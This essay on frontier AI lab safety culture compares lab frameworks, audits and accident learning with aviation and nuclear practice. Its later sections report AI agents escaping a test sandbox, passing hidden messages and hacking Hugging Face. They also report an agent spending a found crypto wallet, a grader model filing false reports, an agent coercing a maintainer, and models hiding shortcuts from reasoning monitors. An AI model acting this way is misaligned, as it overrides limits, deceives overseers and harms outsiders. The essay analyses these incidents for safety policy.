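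METR applied similar thinking to companies in 2023. It argued that conditional policies should appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI and to people who thought it too early to worry about catastrophe. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a fuller case in 2024, arguing that if-then commitments could reduce the risks without slowing AI down needlessly.

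Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, more companies promised to publish frameworks. Twelve had done so by the time *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the published frameworks. Six others that made the promise, including the French developer Mistral, had not.

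The frameworks were weakest on the most burdensome promise, which was to stop if safeguards proved inadequate. None of the twelve companies scored above 50 per cent for this commitment. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at its most dangerous capability level. Meta promised to stop if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", which does not require it to do so.

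Many of the warning signs were also vague, and some became vaguer. One of Google DeepMind's was a model that substantially accelerated AI research, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 pace. In the next version, the company removed the example and replaced the dates with "historical rates". Without the example of a doubling, which might be measurable, people can argue indefinitely about what counts as "substantially".

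Several labs also judged their own risks against their competitors'. Anthropic said in its earlier policy that it might lower its safeguards if a rival had already built an equally dangerous model without them. If every lab does this, they can all become less careful without breaking a promise. NASA's standard for cracked turbine blades loosened in a similar way, even though NASA had no competitors.

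The labs had least to offer on catastrophic misalignment. Amazon spent nearly three pages detailing how it would stop people from stealing its models, including the encryption standards it would use, and scored 74 per cent for this. For measures against loss of control, the best score was 30 per cent and the median was 6 per cent. Most labs described research they hoped to do, which is understandable while alignment remains unsolved. An if-then commitment can avoid a dispute about how likely a hazard is, but it still needs a remedy, and for misalignment the labs have largely not specified one.

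A lab can also leave out a risk it doubts is real. The Canadian developer Cohere excluded the risk of AI acting autonomously or copying itself because it considered the research too immature.

### Anthropic drops the pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed its unilateral commitment to pause. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons.

The first was that the company often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other labs to act, but its uncertainty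 made the case hard to argue.

The second reason was that governments had moved slowly on safety and were giving priority to economic growth and competition. The third was that the protections it had in mind for its most capable future models might be impossible for one company to provide. It cited a study by the RAND research institute that found security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

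An executive gave TIME magazine the commercial version of the argument, saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

Anthropic faced the same two problems as Ann and Ben, a disputed warning sign and an unwelcome cost. The cost seems to have mattered more. In 2025, the company was unsure whether the threshold for biological weapons risk had been reached, but it still built filters to block dangerous requests and answers. It later described the cost as reasonable.

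In place of the pause, Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. It also promises a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some circumstances. These reports give outsiders more to examine than the old policy did, but they do not oblige the company to stop. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by 26 May, according to its list of versions. Revision is reasonable when the technology changes quickly, but an if-then commitment is worth little if the company can rewrite it before the warning sign appears.

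The sharpest public criticism came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic went public. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Its signatories accuse the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They also say it uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and has lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests. The organisers separately cited the loss of the unilateral pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

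The signatories had reached an incompletely theorized agreement. They included the founders of a campaign to pause AI and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build it as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said they "disagree on almost everything". They agreed that Anthropic's claims were misleading without having to agree on how dangerous AI is or what the company should do instead.

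They were right that Anthropic had weakened its pledge, but "quietly" is unfair for the February change. Anthropic announced it and explained it at length, and Stelling and colleagues cite it as a more transparent revision than those of xAI and Google DeepMind. It is harder to say whether the company broke its word. Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, and it says it made this change before its models reached the higher levels. Still, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word. Some of them concluded that no lab's safety commitments are worth anything.

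OpenAI's decision to pause some model work in August 2026 weakens the claim that a company would lose too much by stopping alone. But OpenAI was worried about cyberattacks, which its engineers can test for more directly than misalignment, and it paused only part of its work.

### Rules from outside

Governments have begun to require safety practices, and they have not waited for the labs to agree about misalignment either.

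California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers the models they use internally. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law encourages companies to keep their promises, but also to promise less. The fine is small for a frontier lab. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its share sale, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), which is more than 81,000 times the maximum fine for one violation.

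The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals with culture directly. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. One measure asks signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture" and lists signs of one, such as leaders explaining the framework to staff, staff being able to challenge decisions about risk, staff reporting in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and staff using the channels for doing so. These signs are much closer to INSAG's markers than a published policy is, because a company cannot produce them just by writing a document, though it could still get good survey results by asking easy questions.

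The newest set of requirements is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed to several on 3 December (listed in Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

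| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum standards for those controls into effect, and try to have an independent board committee check that it is keeping to the accord |

The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company can want this whether it fears an AI takeover or an embarrassing security breach, which probably helps explain why Meta and Anthropic signed the same document. But the accord is voluntary, and a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, because there is no deadline for the auditors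 to finish.

### What the ratings measure

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a group that assesses how AI companies manage risk, drew 65 criteria from practices in aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company. Each company was scored from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

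Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54. These figures describe the frameworks of 2025, including the version of Anthropic's policy that still contained the pause. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third.

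Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less on risk culture. The chipmaker Nvidia scored highest, at 75 per cent, for promising regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of danger. Anthropic and xAI each scored 50 per cent, Anthropic partly for compulsory training in information security and xAI partly for saying it might survey its employees about future developments in AI.

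The xAI score shows how little a document can reveal about a company's safety culture. xAI had promised to share its safety test results but released Grok 4 without the report that normally contains them. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which looks beyond the frameworks, gave xAI a failing grade and moved it from fourth place to seventh. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Because they scored what companies had written, a careful company that publishes little may score below a careless one that writes well.

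The five markers of a safety culture help distinguish what the labs promise from what they do. The promises in this table come from the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues rated.

| Marker | A written promise | Some evidence of conduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open reporting of failures | Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation | More than two dozen people described safety disputes at Anthropic and OpenAI to a reporter, without giving their names |
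| A questioning attitude | OpenAI has a safety group that can challenge managers, though leaders may decide without it | Researchers at the labs have opposed company decisions and changed some of them |
| Authority to stop work | OpenAI's board can reverse its managers' decisions | OpenAI paused some model work in August 2026 |
| Resources that survive schedule pressure | An Anthropic executive must see that the policy has enough resources | Labs have run models internally before putting safeguards in place, according to Alan Chan of GovAI |
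| Learning that changes practice | Meta says it will update its framework after observing models in use | Anthropic built better filters in order to meet its own policy |

The evidence of the labs' conduct is mixed and thin, and most of it comes from single events or unnamed people. It is also hard to interpret, since staff may talk to reporters because their managers ignore them or because their workplace tolerates dissent. But the evidence does show that people at the leading labs argue about safety and sometimes win, which no framework could establish. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz reaches a similar judgement of Anthropic, calling its safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

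### What an auditor could find out

An auditor with enough access could check whether a lab does what it says. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes how this might work. It has some of the appeal of an earlier proposal by Stix, one of its many co-authors, because it is meant to be useful even to people who strongly distrust the labs.

One proposal would have auditors examine the whole company, with four levels of assurance. A lab may protect its public model well but give an experimental model, used only by staff, fewer safeguards and more access to company systems. An auditor who tests only the public model could assess it correctly and still misjudge the company.

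| Level | What the auditor does | Could labs do it in January 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Tests one system, usually for a few weeks, with limited access to private information | Yes, and some had run trials |
| 2 | Spends months on systems and company practices, reading internal records and interviewing staff | Soon, with investment |
| 3 | Monitors the company for years and can look into anything | Not yet |
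| 4 | Checks continuously for deliberate deception | Not yet |

The second level is the first at which an outsider could learn much about culture. Auditors would interview staff across several departments and compare the company's actual decision-making with its policies. They could ask who last delayed a release and what happened to that person. At this level they might still miss a company that set out to deceive them. The accord sets a deadline without distinguishing between a few weeks with one model and several months with the staff, which would produce very different evidence.

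Audits can also become empty routines. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely approve what a company has already decided. They think AI developers risk this with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Developers tend to write them after building a model, based on tests that found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers also test engines, but they rely mainly on decisions they made throughout the design. Feakins and colleagues also suspect that arguments about an organisation's culture matter more for more capable systems, because a powerful model that nobody fully understands depends more on the care of the people around it. They therefore object to a suggestion that such arguments matter only for less capable systems.

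Whether an audit avoids this depends partly on who chooses and pays the auditor. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, to wait before moving to or from jobs in the industry, and to work under standard terms so that a lab cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. They also propose an independent body that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

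## Can the labs learn from small incidents as aviation learned from crashes?

A lab cannot learn from an audit how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe, because no model has caused one yet. Aviation regulators have a similar problem, since they must decide whether a new jetliner is safe before it carries passengers, yet they have been right about nearly every design. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) explains how they do this and why nuclear reactor regulators cannot.

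### Billion-hour parts

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects each safety-critical system on a jetliner to run for more than a billion hours, on average, before it fails. Nobody can test this directly, because a billion hours is more than 114,000 years. Even running 1,000 copies side by side would take 114 years.

Engineers instead test the parts for a shorter time and multiply the chances that each will fail. As with reactor shutdowns, this works only if the parts fail independently, which they seldom fully do. Birds fly in flocks, so an aircraft that takes a bird into one engine is more likely to take one into another. The FAA tests for this by firing birds from a cannon into a running engine, using freshly killed ones because thawed birds have lost moisture, but experts still dispute which species to use, how many and at what speed.

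On this evidence, nobody should trust the FAA's figures. But airlines then buy large numbers of almost identical aircraft and fly them nearly around the clock, so anyone can soon compare the figures with experience, and the figures have nearly always held up.

Downer argues that regulators do not really depend on the tests. They look at how earlier jetliners have performed, check that the new one differs only slightly, and assume it will do about as well. Manufacturers make this possible by changing their designs slowly. They waited until military aircraft had used electronic flight controls and composite materials for decades before adopting them, even though both promised to save weight and fuel. Manufacturers also study their failures closely. After two de Havilland Comets were lost in 1953 and 1954, investigators found that the metal had cracked at the corners of the rectangular windows.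 Pressure tests had failed to reveal this weakness, and airliners now have oval windows instead.

A lesson like this applies only if the next aircraft resembles the last. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing overstated such a resemblance by telling regulators that a new subsystem on its 737 MAX-8 had already been proven in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that nobody had explained to pilots, and a series of fatal crashes followed.

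Reactors offer far less experience to draw on. The world had roughly 400 in operation in 2011. Downer argues that even if all of them had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, the record would be about ten times too short to demonstrate the reliability regulators require. Reactors also differ in their coolants, generations and adaptations to local floods and earthquakes. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed that those designs had little bearing on other plants. Downer points out that if one plant's accident is irrelevant to the others, its accident-free years can't be used as evidence that the others are safe.

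He may be too pessimistic about what operators can learn. After Three Mile Island, utilities learned a good deal from one another about training and management, which vary less between plants than the pipework does.

### What a clean record can settle

American plants had run for 400 to 500 reactor-years by the time of the Three Mile Island accident. The president's commission used the lower figure, and *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, a blog post about Rasmussen's report, uses the higher one. A reader of the post replied that the 500 figure might cover only the United States and that the world total was probably 1,000 to 1,500.

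If the chance of a meltdown is *p* per reactor-year, the chance of no meltdown in *n* reactor-years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies these formulas to 500 reactor-years. It also shows the beliefs of an imaginary engineer who starts out 90 per cent confident that *p* is one in a million, but gives some weight to the WASH-1400 draft's figure of one in 17,000 and a little to one in 500.

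| Odds of a meltdown per reactor-year | Chance of at least one in 500 reactor-years | Engineer's belief at the start | Belief if there is no meltdown | Belief if there is a meltdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 500 | 63% | 1% | 0.4% | 67% |
| 1 in 17,000 | 3% | 9% | 8.8% | 28% |
| 1 in a million | 0.05% | 90% | 90.8% | 5% |

The last two columns come from multiplying each starting belief by the chance of what happened, then rescaling the results to add up to 100 per cent. Using 400 reactor-years would lower the chances in the second column to 55, 2.3 and 0.04 per cent, which would make little difference to the argument.

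A clean record barely changes the engineer's mind, because even at odds of one in 500 the industry would have a 37 per cent chance of getting through the period without a meltdown. But a single meltdown cuts the engineer's confidence in the one-in-a-million figure from 90 per cent to 5 per cent. The meltdown has this effect only because the engineer had considered the worse odds possible. Someone who had ruled them out completely would have to put the accident down to bad luck.

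As a rule of thumb, after *n* reactor-years without an accident, one can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of an accident is no higher than 3 in *n* per reactor-year. After 500 reactor-years, that limit is one in 167. Ruling out a chance higher than one in 17,000 would take about 51,000 accident-free reactor-years, or 400 reactors running for 127 years. Ruling out a chance higher than one in a million would take the same reactors 7,500 years.

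A single accident also leaves the accident rate uncertain. One meltdown in 500 reactor-years is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 90 reactor-years to one in 20,000. It took more accidents to narrow the range, and Downer cites later estimates of one serious meltdown per 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years.

The same caution applies to one of Downer's own examples. The supersonic airliner Concorde broke with conventional design in almost every respect. Only 14 entered service, they made about 50,000 flights in 27 years, and one crashed. Downer concludes that Concorde was about ten times less reliable than ordinary jetliners. It probably was less reliable, but one crash in 50,000 flights is consistent with a true crash rate anywhere from about one in 9,000 flights to one in 2 million.

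A lab could do this calculation with tasks instead of reactor-years. Suppose, for illustration, that its AI agents (models that carry out jobs on computers by themselves) finish 10 million tasks without a catastrophe. The lab can then be 95 per cent confident that the chance of a catastrophe is at most 3 in 10 million per task. If the next model does a billion tasks, that limit would still allow about 300 catastrophes.

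Learning from small incidents also assumes that the next model resembles the last. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) looked for serious misbehaviour in simulations using at least 14 models from six developers, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By December, testers were ranking a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders cannot tell how much of GPT-5.5's behaviour carried over, and without a good theory of how models generalise, OpenAI may not know either.

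### Nineteen cases and counting

The labs have many small failures to count, though no catastrophes. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had refused its request. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet during a test and spent money from it, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". A model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to submit false reports of its findings. NACA's committee would have classed these as "potential accidents", which its 1928 form had room to record.

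*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, includes 25 cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions and was deceptive. According to the catalogue, routine monitoring could have caught every documented incident, because no agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence. An incident that escaped all monitoring would not be in the catalogue, so this finding does not show that monitoring would catch every incident.

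The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a test of hacking skill in what was meant to be an isolated system. They were not supposed to communicate, but they found a way to leave each other messages, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and most of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198.

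In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The people who dealt with a related breakdown in early July did not understand what this meant, so they repaired the affected service and resumed testing. The warnings from Davis-Besse had likewise failed to reach the people who needed them at Three Mile Island.

OpenAI afterwards delayed some training and set clearer rules about who can stop a run. Staff who receive the most serious alerts must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also found that agents on this test were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software it supplies to customers. OpenAI was testing its own product, but a difference that large suggests a lab could learn a lot about the arrangements around a model. It can keep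 those arrangements fairly stable while the models change, as utilities did with their training and management.

Labs have to learn from incidents quickly because they soon replace their models. An aircraft manufacturer that took three months to investigate a cracked window would still be building the same aircraft. Most of the 19 cases happened in May or June, but OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. The agent that spent the cryptocurrency in June belonged to the GPT-5.6 Sol family. OpenAI found out in September, and by mid-October it had a new flagship model.

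The labs also have no equivalent of NACA's common form. OpenAI said in a statement, published in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, including cases that do not look like ordinary security breaches. In September it announced its own framework, which covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. NACA's form was more useful for comparing accidents because the Army, the Navy and the civil authorities all used it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) had recommended that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools so that investigators could examine them, much as airlines preserve wreckage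 and flight recorders.

### A penalty that hid the problem

A pilot who pulled the wrong lever and survived had no reason to do it again, but a model that cheats in training without being caught may be rewarded, which makes it more likely to cheat again. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio has suggested that this helps explain the Hugging Face attack. Punishing the model can fail as a remedy if the penalty is applied to the evidence of cheating rather than to the cheating itself.

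Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), talk of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61 per cent over the run. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

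If the signs are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. Anyone judging the model by what it wrote would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, but it had grown by a quarter. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. This was one small run, and the model never went into a product. Still, companies that pay bonuses for low injury figures make the same mistake when their workers stop reporting injuries.

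A lab can also lose this evidence when its models' written reasoning becomes less readable. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's own tests found a substantial decline in how much its Astra model's written reasoning could reveal about potential misbehaviour. Researchers are working on other ways to monitor models, but for now such a lab can detect fewer precursors to learn from.

### Does cheating on a test lead to catastrophe?

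Some misbehaviour happens often enough to measure directly. The AI security company Gray Swan tested 20 models for cheating on everyday tasks. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent of trials and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8 per cent, according to *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes*. OpenAI may therefore have learned something since July, unless its model now cheats in ways the test does not detect.

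*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the claim that such cheating is a sign of worse behavior when the stakes are higher. Small failures are not always a good guide to large ones. BP cut its injuries and spills by about three quarters, but its rig still exploded, because the measures that prevent falls do little to keep a well under control. The pilots whom Fitts and Jones studied were a better source of evidence about fatal crashes, because they had made the same mistakes that killed other pilots.

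AI incidents could be more like BP's injuries or more like the pilots' mistakes, depending on whether they share a mechanism with the feared catastrophe. Most accounts of catastrophic misalignment start with a model that has learned to pursue results by means its developers did not intend. The Hugging Face agents did this, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced similar behaviour, so the incident is good evidence that the first step can happen. But in these accounts the model usually also has to hide its aims for a long time. The agents in July wrote their plans down and caused an outage that drew attention. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", but acknowledged that future incidents might look different.

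Researchers can try to simulate the more dangerous behaviour, as Anthropic did, but like the FAA with the birds, they must then show that the simulation resembles real use in the ways that matter. Anthropic cites one real incident as a warning sign. After a volunteer who maintains a software library rejected an AI agent's contribution, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. This was closer to coercion than to cheating on a test, though it is only one case.

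### Are these comparisons fair?

David Manheim, who studies AI policy, has argued that a safety culture usually requires agreement about the risks, which the AI field lacks. He adds that people pay more attention to dangers they meet at work, while most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on others. Routines such as checklists, he argues, also suit present dangers better. The biologists at Asilomar are a partial counterexample to his first point, since they agreed on containment while disputing whether the danger was real. His other points have weakened since the incidents of 2026. An engineer who has 30 minutes to decide whether to stop an agent is meeting the danger at work and following a routine. But that routine deals with failures OpenAI has already seen, so Manheim's doubts still apply to new kinds of failure.

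In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Critics of the analogy object that AI is software and therefore hard to inspect, that it develops much faster, that private companies lead the work, and that nothing like Hiroshima has produced a consensus about the danger. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close resemblance, because it can supply concepts, encourage bolder proposals or show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a good reason to study the nuclear case, but it does not tell a lab which nuclear practices to copy. That depends on what made a practice work and whether the labs have it, the kind of question Downer asks when he compares reactors with jetliners.

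Kroll and colleagues complain of nearly the opposite, that people wrongly treat AI as too new for the existing science of accidents to apply. They argue that people knew about the hazards before disasters such as Challenger and Chernobyl but failed to act for social, political and economic reasons. OpenAI's missed warning in May fits this account well, but the Comet's windows don't, because tests had failed to reveal the danger.

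Kroll and colleagues also reject questions about AI as a disaster in itself, which they think distract from how harm arises in particular systems of people and machines. This rules out the possibility that most divides the labs from their critics. It also overlooks that AI agents can look for ways around a repair, unlike the parts of a reactor or the landing-gear lever that Chapanis fitted with a rubber wheel. On the day OpenAI brought the repaired service back, the agents found another way onto the internet. But Kroll and colleagues are right that safety depends on the whole organisation, and the 100-fold difference OpenAI found between two set-ups supports their view that testing a model alone is not enough.

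### What made crashes useful

| Field | Harm so far | Could the field recover from the worst case? | Who was at risk | Secrecy | Competition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aviation, 1926–47 | 51 fatal commercial crashes in 1929 alone | Yes | Crews and passengers | Officials withheld findings for five years | Airlines were rivals, but officials could investigate them all |
| Hospitals | Thousands of deaths a year or more | Yes | Patients | Fear of blame and lawsuits discouraged reporting | Little race to be first |
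| Reactors before 1979 | A partial meltdown at a demonstration reactor | Probably | Workers and people living nearby | The AEC withheld its estimates of damage | Manufacturers competed for orders |
| Gene splicing in the 1970s | None known | Unknown | Laboratory staff, and perhaps the public | Few people knew about the patent application | Laboratories raced to clone insulin |
| Frontier labs | Many small incidents, no catastrophe | Perhaps not | Mostly people outside the labs | Labs test many models in private | Intense |

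Aviation could learn from its worst accidents because they were frequent and the industry survived each one. If a misaligned AI caused large-scale, irreversible harm, there might be nobody able to apply the lesson. The labs therefore depend much more on precursor incidents than airlines did, and have more to lose by misreading them.

Pilots also had an unusually personal interest in safety, since their own mistakes could kill them. Doctors and reactor manufacturers mostly put other people at risk. The labs' small incidents have likewise harmed outsiders such as Hugging Face, though in the worst case lab staff would suffer along with everyone else.

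The record on secrecy is mixed. In 1930 a federal supervisor let an airline destroy the wreckage of a crash. OpenAI, by contrast, published a technical report on the July attack, and Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that two independent research firms published theirs on the same day. But outsiders, not OpenAI, revealed that its agents had also used a German wiki as a message board. OpenAI explained that it had considered this similar to cases it had already shared. A lab that discloses 19 incidents can easily seem more dangerous than one that discloses none, although the second may not be looking for incidents.

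Competition could help or hinder the labs in learning from small incidents. Aircraft manufacturers compete hard, yet they put off attractive new technology because a reputation for crashing would ruin them. AI companies may come to see one another's failures as a threat to them all, as American utilities did after Three Mile Island. For now, though, they attract customers with new models, and every new model makes some of their experience with the old one less useful.
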